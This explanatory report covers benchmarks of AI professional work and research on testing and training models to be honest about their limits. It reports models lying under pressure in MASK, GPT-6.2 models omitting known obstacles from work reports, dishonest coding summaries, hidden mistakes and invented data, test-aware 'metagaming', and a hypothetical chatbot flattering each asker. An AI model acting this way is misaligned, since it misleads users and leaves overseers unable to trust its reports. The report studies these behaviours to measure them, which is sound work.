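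The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete a whole freelance project to a professional standard. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built it with Scale Labs. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, totalling more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 per project. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with that of a paid professional, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

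The best automation rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The breakdown in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* is:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best system at launch | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

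Some of the improvement may come from better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the three newest models ran with stronger scaffolding. A user with a plain chat window shouldn't expect the same results.

### Why the two benchmarks give such different impressions

As of October 2025, GDPval reported that the best model matched or beat professionals almost half the time, while the Remote Labor Index reported that the best system did so on one project in forty. Both use a similar standard of success, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in the work they tested.

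Length is one obvious difference, because GDPval tasks take an expert about seven hours on average and the freelance projects about 25. Suppose a project has six parts, all of which must be as good as a professional's, and a model manages each one 75 percent of the time. If the parts are independent, it completes the whole project

$$0.75^6 \approx 18 \text{ percent}$$

of the time. A model could therefore do very well on single tasks and still fail most projects.

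But the O\*NET results suggest that length can't be the whole explanation. Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve for the chance that a reply is usable without editing, where $t$ is the number of minutes a person would need for the task:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1.02 \,-\, 0.27 \log_{10} t)}}$$

This gives 68 percent for a ten-minute task and 54 percent for one that takes 25 hours. If length were all that mattered, models should complete about half of the freelance projects. (Success falls much faster with length in software tests. By the researchers' calculation, the curve there is about four times as steep.)

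The kind of output seems to matter more. A task in the survey might take a person 25 hours of reading and thinking, but the answer is a page or two of text. Many freelance projects end in an animation, a 3D model or an architectural design. GDPval includes some such files too, but many of its deliverables are documents, spreadsheets and presentations. A report may still tie with a professional's despite one clumsy paragraph, but a client can't use a building plan with a missing wall.

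GPT-6 Astra's scores vary widely between tests, so accurate figures could support either a favourable or a sceptical view of the model. In its table of professional benchmarks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 95.9 percent on BenchCAD, 50.0 percent on the company's own design tasks and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench.

The Remote Labor Index and GDPval both provide useful evidence, but neither gives a definitive figure for how much professional work AI can do. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that the tasks in both are well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect models that score higher to be more useful in practice, but say that even high scores wouldn't show that AI could do a digital profession from start to finish. The relevance of a result also depends on the work someone needs done. For example, a school that wants help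 with fractions learns little from how often a model can finish an animation.

### Who marks the work

Experts are expensive, so researchers often have a language model do the grading. Karp and colleagues tested this on the three Polish judgments. They gave GPT-4o the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, and compared its marks with those of the official examiners:

| Written by | Examiners' mark | GPT-4o's mark |
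|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o gave all three papers passing marks, but the examiners failed them all. The examiners' marks for the best and worst papers were 29 points apart, while GPT-4o's were only 5 points apart. GPT-4o ranked Claude's paper first.

The disagreement was mainly about substance. For language and style, the examiners gave 7 points out of 10 to both GPT-4.1 and Claude, and GPT-4o gave them both 8. For the use of legal provisions, worth 30 points, the examiners gave every paper zero and GPT-4o gave every paper 28. The papers cited provisions that were irrelevant or didn't exist, but they read like real judgments.

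Good style can also mislead human examiners who read too quickly. The examiners admitted that the papers had seemed legally sound at first glance, and noted of GPT-4.1's that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". This is also a reason for some caution about the O\*NET ratings, because an experienced worker could give a 7 to a plausible reply without noticing a factual error.

Three papers and one grader, now an old model, are limited evidence about model grading in general. The examiners also knew that AI had written the papers, because legal restrictions prevented a blind comparison, but they said the papers were so far below the human ones that this made no difference. Prejudice might have lowered the models' marks somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain gaps of 51 to 77 points, and citing a law that doesn't exist is an error regardless of who wrote the paper.

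OpenAI had better results with a grader it trained for GDPval. The grader agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. Choosing the better of two deliverables may be easier than marking one on its own, and the experts' disagreement limits how often any grader could agree with them. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human grading.

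The Brookings exams are more exposed to this problem because models both wrote and graded them. If the graders were as lenient as GPT-4o was in Poland, the leading medians of 65 to 79 percent are too high. Models released in 2024 averaged 40.5 percent and those released in 2025 averaged 66 percent. That improvement may be more reliable than the scores themselves, as long as the graders were equally lenient with both groups.

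### What people achieve with the system

The scores discussed so far measure how well a model performs by itself. A hospital or school also needs to know how well its staff, patients or pupils will perform with the model's help, because they can do much worse than the model does alone.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated this for experts who try the model once, check its work, and do the task themselves if they aren't satisfied. The expected time is

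$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's time, $R$ the time to review its work, $w$ the chance that its work is good enough, and $H$ the time the expert needs without help. On average, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39 percent, so

$$T \approx 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes}$$

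GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as the expert, but an expert using GPT-5 was only 1.12 times as fast as one without it. An expert using GPT-4o, which won 12.5 percent of the time, would have finished sooner without it.

With GPT-5.2's 74.9 percent as $w$ and the other numbers unchanged, the expert works a little under twice as fast. An expert who still checked everything would work only about three and a half times as fast even if the model's work were always good enough. A teacher who marks an essay in ten minutes and needs eight to check a chatbot's mark could save at most two minutes per essay.

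The estimate leaves out the cost of a catastrophic mistake that gets past the expert. It also leaves out the time supervisors already spend checking human work, which makes the model look worse than it should.

Unlike an expert, a patient can't review the chatbot's answer at all. She may also leave out the symptom that matters or misunderstand good advice. A chatbot's score on a medical exam doesn't reflect these mistakes, because the question supplies the symptoms and the marker reads the answer correctly. To measure their effect, researchers need to randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not, then compare their decisions.

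Bean and colleagues published a randomised study of chatbots as medical assistants for the public in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Perrett and colleagues cite it among several studies in which language models performed poorly in realistic medical use, despite excellent results on medical benchmarks. A chatbot may be right when it says it passes medical exams, but a patient may learn very little from that about how well she will do with its help.

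In tutoring trials, researchers have to test pupils afterwards without the chatbot, because a pupil can complete more homework with a chatbot and still learn less. If one class has a teacher and a chatbot and the other has only a teacher, better results in the first class support the claim that the chatbot can assist a teacher. They don't show that it could replace one, because both classes had a teacher.

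### Objections to the benchmarks

Perrett and colleagues give three main reasons why they think benchmarks exaggerate how close models are to human experts. Benchmark questions may have been in the models' training text. Researchers rarely check whether a model gets the same task right every time. Most benchmarks also score answers only as right or wrong, so a misspelled command counts the same as a deleted database.

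To show what this hides, they used a 2016 competition for statisticians. Each team had to write one program that would estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets, without seeing the data. The organisers never released the entries, which makes it less likely that a model had learned from them. Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2 in 20 separate attempts, and measured the typical size of the errors:

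$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{7700} \sum_{i=1}^{7700} \left( \frac{\text{estimate}_i - \text{true effect}_i}{\text{standard deviation}_i} \right)^2}$$

Three of the 20 programs didn't run and five were catastrophically wrong. Two of those five had errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, while statisticians would call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. Eight were about as accurate as a mid-ranked human entry, although their margins of error were less reliable. The other four did worse than most human entries. Someone who asked once would therefore have been as likely to get an unusable program as a decent one.

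All eight decent programs used an existing software package written by people. The nine that ran but didn't use it tried to build their statistical method from scratch and made subtle mistakes.

This is good evidence that an average can hide terrible failures, but it covers only one task and one model. It also compares 20 raw attempts with entries that human teams had chosen to submit. Anyone who ran the programs would have noticed that three crashed, and would probably have questioned an estimate in the billions. Perrett and colleagues reply that people don't always check, and point to a leading law firm whose filings cited invented case law. One of the five catastrophic programs was off by only about three standard deviations, and a hurried user might well believe its result.

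GDPval partly meets these objections, although Patwardhan and colleagues published it before Perrett and colleagues made them. Its tasks came from professionals' own work, not existing exams. OpenAI ran each model three times on every task, and three people graded each result. But averaging the nine comparisons into one score doesn't show how often a model succeeded on one run and failed on another. OpenAI has also published the 220 tasks, so newer models may have seen them in training.

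To assess the size of errors, Patwardhan and colleagues had experts classify the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's. The experts called about 3 percent of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and roughly another quarter unfit for use. Since GPT-5 lost about 61 percent of comparisons, fewer than 2 in 100 of its deliverables were catastrophic. That rate might be acceptable for a slide deck, but a school that used a chatbot to reply to distressed pupils would be right to refuse it.

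Some of Perrett and colleagues' evidence is weaker than it looks. They say Anthropic claims that models could in theory replace up to 94 percent of computing and mathematical work, but that figure measures exposure rather than replacement. They also mention that the best models got only 10 percent right on a benchmark built to avoid leaked questions. That benchmark is Humanity's Last Exam, on which OpenAI reports 59.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra without tools. The score alone isn't enough to tell whether the rise reflects greater ability or leaked questions.

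### Checking claims about the four teaching tasks

None of these benchmarks tests the imagined school chatbot, so judging its claims about fractions, essays, distress and supervision requires some extrapolation. The verdicts below apply to each claim as worded, and a trial of the actual product could overturn them.

| Claim by the chatbot | Closest evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I can usually write a usable explanation of a mistake with fractions." | Experienced workers rated 61% of replies to education tasks usable without editing | Supported, with frequent failures |
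| "A teacher always has to rewrite my explanations." | The same ratings, with better results from newer models | Too modest |
| "Pupils learn as much from me as from a teacher." | Ratings of written replies don't measure learning | Too bold without a trial that tests pupils afterwards |
| "I mark essays as reliably as an experienced teacher." | GPT-4o gave 85 to 90 points to papers that examiners gave 8 to 37 | Too bold without a comparison on the school's own essays |
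| "I can check whether an essay has all the required parts." | GPT-4.1 extracted details from legal cases with about 98% accuracy | Supported, if essays are similar to legal cases in this respect |
| "I can tell when a pupil is in distress." | GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and the O\*NET survey don't count missed cases or false alarms | Untested by these benchmarks |
| "I would notice a pupil who had gone quiet in class." | The product has no camera or microphone in the classroom | Too bold |
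| "I can't supervise a class." | The product has no body and can't see or hear the room | Supported |

The verdict on essay marking is the most likely to change. It draws on a test of GPT-4o marking legal judgments in Polish, and a current model with a clear mark scheme may be much better at marking school essays.

Verdicts also go out of date as models improve. A chatbot that said in 2023 "an expert would usually prefer a professional's work to mine" was almost certainly right, since even GPT-4o, released the following year, won only 12.5 percent of its GDPval comparisons. The same sentence is false for this kind of task if the chatbot runs on GPT-5.2, because experts rated that model's work at least as good as the professional's 74.9 percent of the time. A model that learned the sentence from old text could repeat it without being dishonest.

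Other modest claims have remained true. "I can't complete most freelance projects to a professional standard" was true of the best system in October 2025 and still true in July 2026, though the success rate had risen more than sixfold. Mertens and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the best models will complete most of the text tasks in their survey to at least the minimum standard 88 to 97 percent of the time. They call this an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. If a student asks a chatbot today whether to train as a teacher, several of the table's verdicts may be wrong by the time the student starts work. The verdict on supervising a class should last longer, because the job requires a physical presence that better text can't provide.

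## Testing and training honesty about limits

A trial can show that a chatbot's claim about its marking is false, but not whether the chatbot was mistaken or misleading. To find out which, researchers compare the claim with what the same model says when the prompt doesn't push it towards a particular answer.

### How MASK tells lies from mistakes

The MASK benchmark makes this comparison for more than 1,500 examples. It could work in much the same way for a self-assessment. Take the statement that a chatbot's marks are within one grade of an experienced teacher's at least 80 percent of the time:

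1. The researcher applies pressure, for instance by telling the model to write a leaflet that will persuade a head teacher to buy the product.
2. The researcher asks about the same statement neutrally, both directly and indirectly, for instance by asking whether a second person should check the marks.
3. Another model, acting as a judge, sorts each reply into yes, no or no clear position.
4. A program compares the results. A yes in the leaflet and a consistent no under neutral questioning count as a lie, while a yes throughout counts as honest, even if a trial proves it wrong.

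A separate accuracy score compares the neutral answers with the truth.

Ren and colleagues use the judge only to sort replies, because it was unreliable when asked to decide directly whether two replies matched. Their hand labels for 150 examples agreed with the automatic results 86.4 percent of the time. They also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o, in effect, whether its earlier replies had been honest. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6 percent of cases, not counting evasive replies.

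Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 percent of examples, Llama 3.1 405B in 28.0 percent, and Grok 2 in 63.0 percent. Perhaps one in seven of these verdicts is wrong, so the difference between Claude and Llama means little, but Grok 2's rate is too far above both for such errors to explain the gap.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure that MASK uses, which include asking a model to invent statistics or to stand by a falsehood it has already told. The most useful kind for self-assessments gives the model the true facts privately, in its instructions, and encourages it to tell the user something else. A researcher could put a product's real trial results in the instructions and add a request to reassure buyers. The researcher would not need to establish what the model believes, because the correct figure would be in its input.

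MASK would still miss much of what makes self-assessments misleading. Its honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, and evasions don't count as lies. A model that answered everything with "I can assist but not replace" would probably get a perfect score. The benchmark also covers only explicit falsehoods, so a model could leave out a known weakness without losing points. It excludes disputed questions, so it couldn't include the question of whether AI can replace teachers.

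Ren and colleagues also avoid prompts that claim to offer new evidence, because these could change what the model believes. Such prompts complicate self-assessments. If a company's instructions say that its product agrees with teachers 95 percent of the time, a model that repeats the figure may believe it.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Many benchmarks discourage models from admitting ignorance. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that on a question with four choices, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Training a model to do well on such tests therefore teaches it to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

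Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a benchmark that makes bluffing costly. It has 6,000 questions in fields that include health, law and business, and each has a short, exact answer, such as the energy in a ton of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no search tools. Their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. With $c$ correct answers, $p$ partly correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ questions declined, the score is

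$$100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

At launch in 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 (high) answered 39 percent of questions correctly but gave a wrong answer to 81 percent of the rest, which works out to a score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16 percent correctly but scored slightly higher, at about −6, because it gave a wrong answer to just 26 percent of the rest.

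Scores have since risen a great deal. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The rise isn't due to easier questions, because version 1.1 drops questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores.

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent, but Gemini 4 Carbon is much better at declining to answer when it doesn't have the right answer. The total score combines these two abilities. Fable's score of 46 implies that it answered about 22 percent of questions incorrectly, which is roughly two-thirds of those it didn't get right. For Gemini, that share was only 11 percent. Together with its score, this implies that it answered about 59 percent of questions correctly and 5 percent incorrectly.

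Which of them is better depends on the cost of a mistake. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that answer questions from a set of documents, subtracts four points for each wrong answer. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, answering pays only when the chance of being right is at least

$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

A model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 50 percent in AA-Omniscience, or above 80 percent with a penalty of four. At the higher penalty, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 40 and Fable 5.1 about −20. Fable might decline more often if the prompt specified the penalty, since the AA-Omniscience prompt specifies only that declining is better than being wrong. A patient asking about drug doses should probably prefer the higher penalty.

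Declining to answer also has drawbacks. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other subjects, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave matching descriptions for 38.8 percent of subjects. Llama declined more often and hallucinated on 30 percent, compared with 59 percent for Gemma. But GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which the researchers consider too many. That is hard to judge from the refusal rate alone, because a model that doesn't know half the answers should decline half the questions.

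### What OpenAI and Anthropic test

Developers publish system cards, which report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. Some of these tests are closer to self-assessment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate sections on hallucinations, deceptive interactions with users, a broken search tool and "blocker deception". The last presumably tests whether a model hides an obstacle that stopped it from finishing a task.

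The blocker test also appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November. The two GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to the passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. For example, a chatbot grading thirty essays might not tell the teacher that it couldn't open three of them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Not solved* that OpenAI had already disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes or making up data in September.

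Anthropic's results on how honestly its models report finished work are more encouraging. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's reading of the June system card, puts the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6 percent for Fable 5 and 65.2 percent for the older Sonnet 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for hallucinations and for resistance to false premises and to pressure to back down. Resistance to false premises matters when a user assumes that the chatbot can already do a paralegal's job.

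Anthropic also measures "wet blanket" replies, which it describes as excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. It found that Claude Sonnet 5 gave slightly more of these than Sonnet 4.6, though it hallucinated and flattered users much less. A developer who measured only hallucination and flattery would have missed this increase, although a discouraging tone isn't the same as underclaiming.

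The tests cover different kinds of statement:

| Test | What the model makes statements about |
|---|---|
| MASK | Facts about the world |
| AA-Omniscience | Facts about the world, with the option to decline |
| OpenAI's blocker deception | Obstacles met during a task |
| Anthropic's coding summaries | Work the model has just done |

None of these tests seems to involve asking a model in advance whether it could do a task, let alone a job. A good result on the last two would make a model's claim to have checked every essay more believable, but wouldn't show that it can predict how well it will mark them.

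In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers" and that external testing produced consistent findings. This is the company's assessment, but a researcher could ask Opus 5.5 whether it can replace these staff and compare its answer. Anthropic has since launched Fable 5.2, which it says matched or outperformed recent models on most alignment measures, according to Goel in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. That summary does not show how the model did on honesty in particular.

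### A proposed test of the replacement question

No published study appears to test directly how honestly and accurately models answer when asked whether they can replace human professionals. In the design proposed here, researchers first run trials of one actual product on several tasks, which is the expensive part. They should finish these trials before they question the chatbot, so that nobody can choose the tasks to suit its answers.

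The researchers then ask whether the product could replace a teacher, using ten wordings and four askers: a teacher who fears for her job, a manager who wants to cut staff, a parent, and someone who gives no information. Some wordings should lead towards yes, some towards no, and the rest should be neutral. With 20 separate conversations for each combination, that makes 800 replies. If half the replies to one asker claimed that the product could do the job, the margin of error on 200 replies would be about 7 percentage points:

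$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.07$$

The true uncertainty is larger, because ten wordings are a small sample of all the ways people might ask.

Next, the researchers would split each reply into single claims. For example, "I can mark essays reliably, but a teacher must take responsibility" contains one claim about ability and one about authority. They would compare only the first with the trial and check the second against the law. They would have to set aside forecasts about AI in ten years' time.

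Two people then read each ability claim and write down the success rate that a head teacher would take it to imply. They shouldn't know which model made the claim, who asked, or what the trial found. Someone would have to delete phrases that reveal who asked, such as "as a teacher, you already know". The two readers will sometimes disagree about what "reliably" means, and the study should report how often. If they can't assign a rate, the claim is too vague to check. The study should report the share of vague claims separately, because otherwise a model could avoid every error by making only vague claims.

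Suppose the trial found that the product succeeds on 80 percent of essays and 90 percent of fractions problems, and that its claims imply these rates:

| Task | Trial result | Claim to the manager | Claim to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking essays | 80% | 95% | 70% |
| Explaining fractions | 90% | 100% | 75% |

The four errors are +15, −10, +10 and −15 points, so the average error is

$$\frac{15 - 10 + 10 - 15}{4} = 0$$

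Half of the chatbot's claims are too bold (more than 5 points above the trial result) and half are too modest (more than 5 points below it). All the bold claims go to the manager and all the modest ones to the teacher, so the chatbot may be telling each of them what they want to hear. A study that averaged over askers would have missed this, because the errors cancel out and make the chatbot look perfectly accurate.

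The researchers could look for lies as well as mistakes by repeating the questions with instructions to write a sales pitch, then comparing the replies as in MASK. This would also show how often a model has no stable answer to contradict.

A model might also recognise patterns in the test and adjust its answers. OpenAI has warned that models can do this, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, a news report from December 2026. The effect can make a model look worse than it is in real work. In one OpenAI study, models with high scores for "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about how a test works) obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. Using the wording of real users' questions would make the test harder to recognise.

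### Changing the instructions

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be honest. When Ren and colleagues added such an instruction, MASK honesty scores rose by 12.2 percent for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 percent for Llama-2-13B, two small, old models. They also recorded how the models' internal activity differed under honest and dishonest instructions, then trained a small add-on to shift it towards the honest side. This raised the scores by 6.6 percent for the 7B model and 13.1 percent for the 13B model.

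Neither method gives a model new information about its limits. At best, each brings what the model says under pressure closer to what it says without pressure. A chatbot that sincerely overrates its marking would still overrate it afterwards.

A developer can also tell a model to decline when it lacks the evidence to answer. In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), this instruction stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from answering questions they should have declined, but they also declined 10 percent of the questions they could have answered. A second test in the same study couldn't have detected this side effect because all 100 of its questions lacked the necessary evidence, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100 percent.

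Another option is to ask for a model's confidence separately from its answer. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, call this Answer-Free Confidence Estimation. The model sees the questions and gives only its confidence, then answers them in a separate request. This should help because models tend to be more confident in an answer once they regard it as their own.

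Xu and colleagues tried the method with Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on two sets of exam questions. It significantly reduced overconfidence and made confidence vary more with the difficulty of the questions. The second result matters more, because subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would also reduce overconfidence but would leave the difference between easy and hard questions unchanged. The method therefore seems to bring out information the models already had but weren't using, although this may be information about what everyone finds difficult rather than about the models' own weaknesses.

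Asking a chatbot to forecast its success separately from solving the task is unlikely to be enough for professional work, because Barkan and colleagues did this and still found overconfidence in every model they tested.

### Training on what happened

A model can learn more from its results than from an instruction. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in text games that include household tasks. At every step, the model stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. If it stated a confidence of $c$, its reward for that number was

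$$1 - (c - Y)^2$$

where $Y$ was 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. Suppose the true chance is 20 percent. Stating 20 percent earns 0.84 on average, stating 50 percent earns 0.75 and stating zero earns 0.80. Both boasting and false modesty cost the model something.

In the household game, the model's average confidence fell from 47.5 percent to between 8 and 16 percent, depending on the version of the training. Only 5.7 percent of steps belonged to successful attempts, so most of this fall was justified. The fall doesn't show that the model had learned to tell which tasks it would fail, because it could have learned only that it usually fails.

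Scores on the first three steps of each attempt roughly separate the two. About 20 percent of those steps belonged to successful attempts, so a model that always predicted 20 percent would have a Brier score of 0.16. The untrained model scored 0.229, and the trained versions scored between 0.137 and 0.157. Always predicting 20 percent would therefore have produced about three-quarters of the best version's improvement and nearly all of the worst version's.

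The remaining improvement reflects some real knowledge. The AUROC for those steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Before training, when the model always chose its most likely response, its first forecast was exactly 50 percent on every task in a sample of 64. After training, its first forecasts were somewhat related to which tasks it would complete. In the household game, it did not get better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, but in a second game it did, early in each attempt. The model became better informed about its limits, while its success rate in the household game stayed almost the same.

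A chatbot trained this way on marked essays could learn which essays it tends to mark badly. It would not learn how well it handles people in distress unless the training included such cases with known outcomes. If the company later gave it better tools, its forecasts could underestimate its performance, because it would have learned how often the old product failed.

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) describes a training method that rewards a model for saying when a question is beyond it. The model answers the same question several times, and training teaches it to keep an answer when most attempts agree and withhold it when they don't. The researchers report that this method balances answering and declining better than the methods they compared it to, including on kinds of questions that weren't in the training.

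Training a model on how much its attempts agree gives it some useful information, because disagreement is often a sign of guessing. But a model can also be consistently wrong. If it was trained on outdated claims about language models, it may answer every time that it can't read a photograph of a pupil's homework. Because those answers agree, the training would make the model more certain of a limit it doesn't have.

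### Sounding humble without knowing more

Suppose a chatbot claims 90 percent success at both explaining fractions and spotting distress, and the true rates are 90 and 60 percent. Its developer rewards lower estimates until it claims 75 percent for both. Its average overconfidence has fallen from 15 points to zero, but a head teacher still can't tell from its claims which task needs more supervision. The chatbot now also underestimates its success with fractions, which it previously estimated correctly.

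Models can easily change their tone because their stated confidence depends partly on the role they are playing. When Xu and colleagues told models to answer as an expert or as a layman, the models' confidence shifted to fit the stereotype, but their accuracy stayed the same. Training that rewards humble language could have the same effect as the layman's role.

A chatbot can become less flattering and less accurate at the same time, so a plainer tone is not a reliable sign of accuracy. In late October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version made more factual errors than the previous one, released three weeks earlier, on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score on a set of health questions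 fell from 50.4 to 48.2, even after an adjustment for length. It was still more accurate than the August model.

To check whether training has only made a model sound less confident, developers can subtract a constant from the old model's forecasts so that their average matches the new model's, then compare the two sets on tasks that weren't in the training. The training has improved the model's judgment only if the new forecasts are better at predicting failures.
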